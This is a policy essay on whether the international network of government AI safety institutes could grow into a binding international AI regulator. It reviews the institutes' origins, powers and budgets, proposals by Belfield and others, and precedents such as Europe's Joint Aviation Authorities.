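# The network of AI safety institutes as the starting point for an international AI regulator

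## What is the network of AI safety institutes?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. Since November 2024, ten such bodies have worked together in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October 2026.

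The main work of an institute is evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed in partnership with CAISI. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, because the same procedure could yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which got roughly half the answers right, and the best got about two thirds. The researchers were more surprised that models usually kept answering even after recognising that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The evaluation only measures the models and doesn't require any developer to change them.

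In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. They found that all three did research, worked on standards, and cooperated with industry and other governments, but that none had regulatory powers.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 the UK government announced a task force on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. In November it made the task force a permanent institute, timing the change to coincide with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a joint statement there, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do, that these models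 could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and that many of the risks cross borders. They also resolved to support an international network of scientific research on AI safety.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, gives the fullest explanation of why a government should do its own testing. Companies did most of the evaluations of their own most advanced models, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests need secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that only governments hold. Ministers also needed to understand the technology to make good policy for it. The government wanted early warning of rapid advances in AI, so it gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise" from them.

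On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed on how to divide responsibility for safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the agreement. Developers design and carry out safety tests. Governments are responsible for the overall legal framework, including setting standards, and ensure that someone outside the company also evaluates the model. The governments also planned to work towards shared testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

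At the next summit, on 21 May 2024, the same eleven governments signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It described their plans in more detail, which were to make their technical methods compatible, exchange or jointly create evaluations, share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor harms and safety incidents, and promote the adoption of international standards. Its closing paragraph expressed a shared ambition to build a network. The UK government's press release that day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, listed Japan and Singapore among the countries that had already set up their own institutes.

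The launch followed in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with a slightly different cast. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become members, though the EU's AI Office takes part. Kenya had not signed the Statement of Intent. Its minister had joined the wider group behind the next day's ministerial text, 

 which "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) reproduces, and six months later Kenya was a founding member.

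*The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), the members' mission statement, describes them as "technical organisations" and lists four areas of work. The first is research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems. The second is testing, where the members hoped to build common best practices, partly through joint exercises in which several members test the same model and compare methods and results. The third is guidance, which means shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results. The fourth is inclusion, and here the members planned to share information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development.

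The statement's wording is cautious. The members "plan" and "intend", and in each of the four areas they added "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They did not create a secretariat, a voting rule or a budget. They wrote of principles, guidance and best practices, but not of "standards", a word the governments had used at Bletchley and again in Seoul. The omission may be accidental, but it makes the statement weaker, because laws and contracts can refer to a standard but usually not to a best practice.

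The Network has continued this technical work. The UK became its coordinator in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, around the time they completed their first best-practice document for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test other people's models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as at the launch.

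### The ten members

The table gives the position in late 2026. "Legal powers" means powers to bind AI developers.

| Member | Body | Parent ministry | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None known |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None known |
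| European Union | European AI Office | European Commission (DG Connect) | Enforces the EU AI Act |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | None known |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through its Information-technology Promotion Agency | None |
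| Kenya | Government office, unnamed in the Network's announcements | Not stated | None known |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT | None known |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Digital Development and Information, through the Infocomm Media Development Authority | None known |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None |
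| United States | CAISI, under its new name since autumn 2026 | Department of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | None; its standards work is voluntary |

Araujo and colleagues found that the European AI Office was the only institute with regulatory powers. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the think tank CFG, reached the same conclusion and said that the other institutes would "only guide regulation, not make it". Neither survey profiles the Australian, Kenyan or South Korean body, so "none known" for those three is a weaker finding than "none" for Japan and the UK.

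The members also have very unequal budgets. CFG put the initial investment in the British institute at over £100 million, compared with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for Canada's and 10 million US dollars a year for the American one. The American figure has not changed, and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, put it at about one-eighth of the British budget. Two former officials also told AP that the American centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, so the centre may answer to more than the parent ministry listed in the table.

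### Four different jobs

People tend to conflate four activities when they discuss "AI oversight", and assessing the case for or against the Network as a future regulator requires distinguishing them. DualChem again serves as the example.

Testing a model produces a finding, such as how often it answers dangerous chemistry questions. A standard is a written agreement on how to do the test, for instance how many attempts the model gets at each question and how to score them. Araujo and colleagues distinguish between developing a standard and setting one. An institute may develop a standard, by working out the best method and drafting it, without having the authority to turn the draft into a rule that companies have to follow, which is what setting it means.

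A body that oversees compliance checks whether a developer ran the test before release and reported the result honestly. It needs access to the developer's records and models, and the developer must not be free to withdraw that access when the overseer's questions become unwelcome. A regulator makes binding rules and can enforce them by fining a company or keeping a model off the market.

One agency can do several of these jobs, which is perhaps why people confuse them. The AP reporters drew a comparison with US car safety, where a single federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. An order signed by the US president in June 2026 also combines roles. It told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.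 Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that combining these roles leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Developers take part voluntarily. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

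Of the four jobs, the founders gave the institutes testing. In the British institute's founding paper, the UK government wrote that "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." It added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test, and that the institute would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release a model. The government also wrote that the institute's work would depend on access to the models, which was not guaranteed and relied on a pledge from the companies.

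The institutes' roles in standards differ. The British institute was to support standardisation and best practice in evaluation, while the AI Standards Hub, a separate body under the Alan Turing Institute, handled standard-setting. The US government went further. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the Commerce Secretary told CAISI in June 2025 to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. A typical example of this work is a set of ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, which CAISI drew up with two security agencies in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes these as voluntary too.

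The founding documents come closest to giving the institutes a regulator's role when they discuss oversight. The British paper's list of possible research projects includes methods to verify compliance with the regulatory frameworks of the UK "or other countries". So the government imagined its institute developing tools for inspections that someone else would carry out. The Seoul signatories spoke of monitoring harms and incidents, which is different from checking whether companies follow rules, and there were no common rules to follow. The leaders in Seoul evidently knew the difference, since the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) offers their support to safety institutes and, in the same sentence, to "supervisory bodies".

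Araujo and colleagues argue that their lack of power helped the first institutes, which could stay small, hire researchers quickly and avoid political fights over regulation. They also suggest that companies opened their models to government testers partly because they expected harsher measures if they refused. These two advantages conflict somewhat, because an institute without powers relies on the threat of legislation for leverage, and that leverage shrinks when companies stop believing the government might legislate. In an early sign of trouble, journalists reported in April 2024 that companies were failing to give the British institute the access it wanted, which the institute denied.

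Some policy authors have argued that the network of AI safety institutes, which governments built to test models, could grow into an international regulator, meaning a body with authority from states to set binding rules for AI developers or governments and to check or enforce compliance. According to this growth argument, shared evaluation leads to common standards, common standards to joint oversight by several states, and joint oversight to an international regulator. The founders did not promise this, although the British government did write that its institute would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". Each further step would need something that testing alone does not supply: agreement among governments with different interests, access that companies cannot take back, or a transfer of authority that states seldom make willingly. The question is whether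 joint testing by ten institutes makes any of these more likely.

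## Who proposed that it become a regulator, and by what steps?

The proposal is older than the institutes. In June 2023, five months before the Bletchley Park summit, the British prime minister and two former party leaders each called for global AI regulation centred in Britain.

The first statement came from Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, who said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) of 12 June that he wanted the UK to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation as well as its intellectual home. He pointed to £100 million for the government's new task force, and to a promise from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give early or priority access to their models for safety research. He also announced the summit. But he did not name a regulator or a law through which the UK would take on this role.

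The next day, Tony Blair and William Hague, once leaders of Britain's two largest parties, proposed a national laboratory in *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023). The laboratory, given the placeholder name Sentinel, would test and study advanced AI and aim to become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. The UK would start it alone and invite allies to join, rather than wait for an agreement. At first Sentinel would work on good practice in the leading companies, which might pledge to open their code and models to it. If enough countries backed the scheme, access could become a legal duty. International legislation might make membership compulsory for AI companies above a certain size, and companies might need a Sentinel evaluation before supplying their most capable models to participating governments. Within five years, by 2028, the laboratory was to form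 the regulatory function for the whole field. Blair and Hague compared this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

They joined research to regulation because nobody has a theory of how large models behave. Researchers keep discovering new abilities in existing models, so a regulator has to keep studying them as it regulates, rather than write its rules first and enforce them later. They summed this up in the slogan "regulation is research; research is regulation". They also wanted the laboratory to be well funded. They put DeepMind's budget before its merger with Google at about £1 billion a year, and thought it better to fund nothing than a laboratory too small to matter globally.

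This is a good argument that an AI regulator needs a laboratory, but a weaker one that a laboratory will become a regulator. Many parliaments would have to grant the regulator's powers, and Blair and Hague made those powers conditional on international support. The institute the government founded that November closely resembled the laboratory half of Sentinel but did not include the regulator.

### Belfield's five phases

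In September 2024, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed an International AI Agency that could start from institutes that already existed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the agency three jobs taken from the IAEA: writing safeguards, meaning shared rules for developing AI safely; monitoring and inspecting; and helping member states benefit from the technology. Belfield called his five-phase route "stylized" and expected it to take years or decades, but he noted that the IAEA also began small, with safeguards covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

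In the first phase, the institutes would start by testing the next generation of models. Belfield expected them to do this during 2025 and listed GPT-5 and Claude 4 among the models likely to be tested. The institutes would mainly check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems, and they would share the results with partner governments, at least confidentially.

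Belfield also had a political reason for wanting this evidence. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" had objected that the major powers do not agree on the danger from AI as they did on the nuclear danger in 1957. Belfield conceded that scientists did not agree about future models, but replied that evaluations would replace speculation with measurements. His reply assumes that companies will give testers access to their models and that governments will find the results convincing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, records the same objection and adds that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. Belfield's reply doesn't address this second objection, which is especially serious for a plan that may take decades.

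In the second phase the institutes build up the Network. They set up secure channels for sharing test data and news, such as when a company plans to start training a model. They test models together, and they may divide the work, so that one institute studies the inner workings of models while another studies whether models help people acquire dangerous biological skills. Belfield expected companies to welcome this, since otherwise they would have to supply the same information in a dozen different formats.

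The rest of the route depends on a claim Belfield made about this phase. He wrote that if the institutes agree on the best way to evaluate some risk and then implement it in their domestic regulatory regimes, "that would be a standard". Suppose the members agree that a chemistry test should give a model ten attempts at each question. This is only a best practice. If Canada and Japan then each pass a law requiring developers to test that way, the two countries have a common standard, although no international body has set one. The claim is sound, but it assumes that there are domestic regimes into which the institutes can write their methods. Outside the EU, most of the institutes would first have to persuade a legislature or a ministry, and joint testing doesn't remove that need.

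In Belfield's third phase, ministers would take over at the AI summits. In Seoul, they had already planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe without further precautions, and sixteen companies had promised to publish policies saying what they would do at different levels of capability. Later summits would turn these plans into safeguards, such as protecting models against theft. The research organisation RAND had defined five levels of security, and governments could agree on which level a model needs as it becomes more capable. By Belfield's account, no company had reached the third level at the time. He also wanted a permanent secretariat for the summits to continue work between meetings and follow up on the companies' promises.

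The third phase depends on the summits continuing to focus on safety, and there was already reason to doubt that they would. Before the Network first met, *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the summits were shifting towards adoption and innovation, and that safety would be one of five topics at the next one, in Paris.

The next step is monitoring, which means comparing what companies and states have promised with what they do. The early checks would need little more than reading. They would establish whether a company published the policy it promised, notified the authorities before releasing a model, gave outside assessors access, and kept its security at the level its own policy required. Later checks would use cryptography. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly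 chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. Belfield doesn't say who would do the monitoring at this stage, although he expected the institutes' findings to feed into it. He assumes that the promises will be precise enough to check. He also assumes that there will be few models to check, because he expected progress to come in large jumps every one to two years.

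In the fifth phase, auditors would enter the largest data centres on a trial basis. They might open only randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. This would require chips with unique identifiers and built-in security features, as well as governments and companies willing to let the auditors in. Belfield acknowledged that getting access would be difficult. The US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, and the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came only thirteen years after the agency's founding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys his plan and several others, and finds that they all depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof that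 a training run followed the rules.

On this route, the institutes test and agree on methods, ministers make the commitments, and an agency eventually checks them. None of the five phases is devoted to founding that agency, with a treaty, a budget and a way to make decisions. Belfield says only that the agency could become a shared goal of the Network and the summits. He describes how to prepare for a transfer of authority in much more detail than the transfer itself.

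Belfield proposed a separate Secure Chips Agreement to give states a reason to accept the agency. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He modelled it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports in a similar way. The incentive might be strong, because a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain, and chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. But it would work only as long as the most capable models need enormous numbers of these chips. Belfield acknowledged that his scenarios would become much less relevant if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computing power, or to spread the training over many sites.

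He expected an agency of US allies, without China. Rivalry between the US and China, Chinese objections to the export controls and fears of espionage all made Chinese membership unlikely. This is a problem for his argument that states would join partly to be sure nobody else is cutting corners, because the agency couldn't give its members that assurance about China. They would have to rely on the export controls to keep Chinese developers short of chips, and the controls wouldn't show how safely those developers use the chips they have.

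Belfield wrote two months before the Network's first meeting, at a time when the US government required developers to report their largest training runs. He treated this requirement as the base of a domestic regime that would grow stricter. His plan is a forecast that assumes the main governments will keep moving in the same direction.

### A treaty that gives the institutes a say over pauses

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty". Its proposal starts with the transfer of authority rather than ending with it. Rebecca Scholefield and Otto Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival.

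Their treaty would regulate models whose training uses more than a certain amount of computation. The institutes would set and revise this threshold. Scholefield and colleagues leave the figure open, and the thresholds in the proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during its development, at intervals that the institutes approve, and with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each uses.

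The abstract describes a network of institutes "with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable", which would make it an international regulator. Under the detailed recommendations, the institutes judge the risk, but "states parties should ensure" that development stops, and states bear the ultimate responsibility for enforcement. That would make the network closer to an expert panel whose finding obliges governments to act. The difference would matter most if two institutes disagreed about a model, or if a government ignored a finding against one of its own companies, but the recommendations don't cover either case.

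The treaty would also need mutual recognition, under which each country accepts another's test results as its own. An institute may get deep access, or the necessary security clearance, only for models developed in its own country. If an American institute approved an American model, the British and Japanese institutes would have to rely on its results.

A more basic difficulty is that the institutes would have to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe evaluation as an immature science. They also report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, while one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, because it may answer questions about biology and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. An institute that applied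 the treaty strictly might therefore stop many harmless models, and one that applied it loosely would be guessing about which models were safe. Scholefield and colleagues hope that safety cases will help. In a safety case, the developer makes a structured argument, supported by several kinds of evidence, that the risk stays below an agreed level.

Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to include the United States and China and to cover military as well as civilian models. They admit that governments may not accept any of this until the public sees AI as more dangerous. Since people often react only to actual harm, they recommend systems for reporting incidents in the meantime. Like Belfield, they start from the institutes, but they expect the decisive push for a regulator to come from fear of what AI might do, or from a disaster, rather than from cooperation among the institutes.

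### Inspecting projects or certifying countries

Belfield's agency would inspect projects, which for AI means companies, data centres and training runs. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed an International AI Organisation that would instead certify whole jurisdictions. According to a summary by Scholefield and colleagues, it would develop standards and check that each state complies with them. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so a country that stayed outside would lose customers and suppliers. The proposal is modelled on the UN's aviation and maritime agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization, and on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering.

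The choice between certification and inspection affects what the institutes would have to become. Under certification, national regulators deal with the companies and the international body examines the regulators. Governments might find this easier to accept because no foreign inspector enters a data centre, but the system can miss problems that a national regulator overlooks or deliberately ignores. International inspectors can check the companies directly, but they need a right of entry that companies and security services will resist. Belfield regards the two models as ends of a spectrum. He also points out that the IAEA is backed by a non-proliferation treaty, while the aviation, maritime and financial bodies are not.

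One reason to prefer certification to inspection is that the Network's members are already national bodies. But an ICAO-style organisation certifies how a country regulates, and most of the institutes are not regulators. An inspecting agency could use their testers more directly, but it would need the legal right to demand access, which no government has given the Network.

### The case for a coordinating body

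Most of the experts who advised the Network in 2024 wanted it to coordinate national institutes and leave regulation to governments.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a closed workshop on the question. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a memo of the discussion, reports that participants saw the institutes as evaluators, developers of standards and coordinators of outside testers, and thought a network might coordinate this work internationally. The memo also covers the institutes' coordination with regulatory bodies, which implies that the regulators would be other organisations. Trager co-wrote the memo, and his own plan for a global certifying organisation evidently did not require the institutes to become that organisation.

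Kristina Fort went a little further in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), arguing that the institutes could help fill gaps in international standards. According to Scholefield and colleagues, she recommended that the institutes write some of these standards themselves, because their expertise would let them work faster than established international bodies, although other countries might see the results as less legitimate.

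CSIS valued the Network mainly because shared definitions and methods would let different national rules work together. Countries would measure a property such as robustness on the same scale, and each would decide how much to require. This would not need a single international regulator, which might even get in the way, since countries are meant to be able to keep different rules. CSIS advised the members to choose a few achievable projects, to meet perhaps every six months, and to give more say to those who contribute more, which would favour the United States and the UK. It also thought the Network served American interests, because it let US officials talk directly to the EU officials who were drawing up requirements for US companies. Microsoft, which would be subject to many such rules, funded the paper.

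CSIS thought the institutes themselves might take on a larger role as arbiters, like the US car-safety agency, which awards cars up to five stars. Developers would then compete for good results and advertise them. CSIS's comparison covers only the agency's ratings, not its power to set standards.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another American think tank, published *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024). The paper called the Network "not a standard-setting body" and treated it as a gathering rather than an organisation. It proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote and lead working groups, countries with newer efforts would join the groups without a vote, and companies, universities and international organisations could contribute as observers. China might join as a non-voting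 member, or individual Chinese institutions as observers. A small secretariat would have permanent places for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, and a few rotating places.

They advised against giving the whole Network access to models before release, because the information was too sensitive to share among ten governments and the Network could not make companies comply. Developers probably cooperated with the British and American governments, they argued, because they had offices in those countries and the governments could put pressure on them. A network of ten institutes would not automatically have the same leverage. They also wanted to keep the Network out of decisions about how much risk is acceptable, because this is more a question of values than of fact. This conflicts with the conditional treaty, under which the institutes would make those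 decisions.

Even so, Adan and colleagues noted that the secretariats of international organisations have often expanded over time, and that a modest start would not prevent something larger later. They objected to an independent centre of power "in the early stages" and did not predict what would happen after that.

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, came closest to the growth argument without naming a regulator as its goal. Its paper *Safer together*, published shortly before the San Francisco meeting, hoped that members would recognise each other's evaluations, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test in every country. It compared three ways to set up a secretariat. A rotating one would share influence but lose continuity, a permanent one in a single country would be stable but might look biased, and one inside the UN or the OECD would gain legitimacy but work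 more slowly. The paper said the meeting could lay "the foundations of a global governance regime", meaning a system of several bodies in which the Network would supply technical knowledge to the UN and the OECD. It also warned that political shifts could make institutes stop working together, and advised them not to depend too heavily on one another.

Before the Network first met, Belfield set out a path to an international regulator. The four groups of advisers who wrote about the institutes in the same period did not. They supported the early steps in his plan for other reasons, chiefly to save money and avoid duplication, so their support for joint testing is not evidence that they expected a regulator to follow.

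### Proposals of 2026

A company, OpenAI, revived the idea in May 2026. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports a briefing by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, on the eve of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. Lehane said that OpenAI would support a global body resembling the IAEA, led by the United States and with China as a member. He suggested that one way to create it was to connect the American centre, CAISI, with the institutes that other countries were setting up. The proposed body resembles Belfield's except in its membership, but Lehane did not set out phases or explain how the connected institutes would acquire authority. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

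OpenAI's more formal plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), was national. Published in June, it called for a federal framework built on existing state laws, with a stronger CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a "US-led international forum" in the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the forum would set standards, analyse risks and act as a check on the companies, and that Altman cited aviation safety, financial standards and the IAEA as models. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. Belfield had proposed much the same bargain, with access to chips. OpenAI sells the technology, so it has an obvious commercial interest in such an arrangement. That doesn't make it a bad idea, but it is a reason to look closely at who would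 write the rules.

Other recent authors look beyond the institutes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for an agency that the UN would convene and American and Chinese negotiators would establish by 2028. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that participants in a policy dialogue generally wanted independent evaluators in addition to the institutes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, credits the British institute with winning more access to unreleased models than any other independent body. It also calls the institutes' limits "structural" and finds that national sovereignty and unequal power constrain international coordination.

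The idea of growth by stages still has support. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) recommends that countries begin by exchanging methods and evaluating models jointly, and then "gradually explore" mutual recognition of the results. For verification, it proposes starting with reviews of companies' commitments and records, then moving to tests of how models behave, and finally to technical checks on hardware and audits that protect confidential data. This order closely resembles Belfield's, but any group of states could follow it, with or without the Network.

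## Why would joint testing lead to joint rules, and has it done so elsewhere?

Belfield supplies most of the reasons why joint testing should lead, step by step, to joint rules. Institutes that share their test results come to agree about the risks. Developers would rather take one set of tests than ten, so they press for a common method. Governments then write that method into national law. Once the law costs their companies money, governments want proof that other countries are not undercutting them with laxer rules, and a common body is the cheapest way to provide it.

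National authorities in aviation, banking and chemicals have also cooperated on tests and rules, in some cases for about fifty years. In Europe, the networks of aviation authorities and banking supervisors became agencies with legal powers. The worldwide committee of banking supervisors and the system for sharing chemical test data never became agencies, although both have lasted longer.

### From test results to a common body

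Sharing technical work brings experts closer together. Safety experts from Europe's national aviation authorities wrote common requirements for aircraft through the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a network that could not make law. For *Framework for assessing the added value of an EU agency*, Schout (2011) interviewed people who had worked with the JAA. He found that the experts solved problems instead of bargaining, and that over the years they moved towards the same high level of safety. But they agreed much faster about hardware than about crews. Limits on flying time affect working conditions and airlines' costs, and better evidence about safety doesn't settle who should bear those costs.

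Governments would face the same difficulty with AI. Two governments may agree that a model correctly answers two thirds of a set of sensitive chemistry questions and still disagree about whether a company should sell it, because each has to decide how much risk to accept. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may accept more.

Companies also prefer a single set of tests. Belfield points out that if national rules differed enough, a developer might have to train its largest model several times to satisfy them all. In aviation, manufacturers pushed hard for a central authority. When governments were drafting the plans, FlightGlobal reported that the manufacturers' association, AECMA, expected "to have to keep the pressure up". But aircraft makers needed approval from national authorities wherever they wanted to sell, whereas an AI developer that faces ten voluntary tests can refuse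 them all. The preference for one test over ten therefore leads to common rules only where governments already require tests. Developers may also hope that the single test will be easy. Schout found that some in the aviation industry supported a European agency in the mistaken hope of "getting governments out".

A common method becomes law only when someone with legal authority adopts it, usually by referring to a voluntary standard in regulation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes. Europe did this with the JAA's work in 1991, when the Council of the European Communities, made up of national ministers, passed a regulation to harmonise aviation requirements. But the law soon fell behind. Schout's interviewees told him the JAA would be working with version 12 of its requirements while European law still contained version 3. Ministry officials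 had to approve each update, and accepting a text that would bind their countries was harder for them than writing it had been for the experts.

AI tests go out of date faster than aircraft requirements, so this problem would be worse for the institutes. A parliament could avoid it by requiring whatever method the institutes currently recommend, but that would give them some of its power to make rules.

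Rules that cost money make states fear being undercut, and Belfield expects this fear to lead them to ask for monitoring. But a government that suspects its neighbours of lax supervision can instead relax its own rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, the High-Level Group on supervision, a panel of experts chaired by the French central banker Jacques de Larosière, advised the EU on how to supervise banks. It saw two possibilities, closer cooperation or "beggar-thy-neighbour" solutions in which every country looks after itself. The group favoured cooperation but evidently thought the other outcome was possible. And as long as testing is voluntary and costs developers little, states have little reason to fear being undercut.

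Governments that do want proof can get it without a common agency. They can inspect each other's systems, or stop accepting certificates from a country that breaks the rules. It is hard to know whether an agency would be cheaper, partly because few people have checked. Schout cites a review of the evaluations of EU agencies, which found that evaluators usually didn't ask how the policy would have worked without an agency. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)595* (2000), which proposed the EU's aviation agency, estimated that the agency would need about 150 staff and €29 million a year, which is not much for a continent's aviation industry. The political sacrifice was greater, because national governments had to give up decisions they were used to making themselves.

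Moving from joint testing to joint rules therefore requires three political decisions, however much testing is done. Governments have to settle how much risk is acceptable. A legislature, or a ministry it has empowered, has to make the tests compulsory. Then several states have to give some of their authority to a common body.

### Why cooperation might spread by itself

Belfield thinks the structures already in place will "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" to harmonise standards and stop countries from free-riding. This resembles functionalism, an old theory of international relations. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political theorist David Mitrany argued that states should start with practical tasks such as transport or health, and create an international agency for each. States would learn to cooperate by doing useful work, without first having to agree on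 a world government.

Ernst Haas developed a theory of how integration happens in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. He argued that cooperation in one area causes problems that states can solve only by cooperating in neighbouring areas, an effect known as spillover. For example, a common market in coal works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal. Companies, unions and officials who benefit from the common authority then ask it to do more. Haas's theory explains why AI developers might lobby for a single test, and why officials who have built a network might want to enlarge it.

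Stanley Hoffmann made the standard objection in 1966, soon after France had boycotted European Community meetings for months to resist majority voting. He argued that governments allow technical cooperation where they expect everyone to gain, but not where it affects their security or their standing in the world. Haas himself lost confidence in the theory in the 1970s. AI testing falls into both of Hoffmann's categories. Scoring a chemistry test is a technical matter, but the score may show that a model would help to make a weapon, and a government may not want to share that even with its allies.

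### Europe's aviation authorities

The JAA is the precedent most favourable to the growth argument. It began as cooperation between experts. In the Cyprus Arrangements of 1990, the national authorities made it more formal and agreed to respect common requirements. According to Schout, about 20 senior experts planned the work and gave each task to a pair of specialists from different countries. They involved the American aviation authority, consulted industry, and usually allowed three months for comments on a draft. A typical new requirement drew only 10 to 20 complaints.

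The JAA combined these common requirements with mutual recognition of certificates. Members that implemented the requirements satisfactorily earned recognition from the others, and could lose it if they repeatedly failed to do so. This gave the JAA some leverage, although it could not take a government to court or issue a certificate on its members' behalf. National authorities also interpreted the requirements differently, and EASA (2013), the agency that replaced the JAA, blames this for higher costs to the industry.

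How much higher is unclear, because Schout's interviewees disagreed. Some said that the parts of the new Airbus A380 would have to go through 27 separate procedures. Others said that joint teams had already certified the A320, A330 and A340, and that member states had routinely accepted the results.

The pressure for an agency came mostly from the EU's single market. From 1988 the European Community gradually opened air transport to cross-border competition, and airlines that competed under common commercial rules needed common safety rules too. This is the kind of spillover that Haas described. The Commission complained that every general rule from the JAA had to go through the Community's own procedures again to ensure democratic control, which gave anyone who had lost the argument a second chance. Some JAA texts also conflicted with Community law, though the Commission accepted that they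 were "certainly satisfactory in terms of safety".

The JAA's success also made ministries want more control. They disliked technicians making European agreements without them, and worried that the technicians ignored the social and environmental effects of aviation. Functionalists would expect good technical work to win governments over instead.

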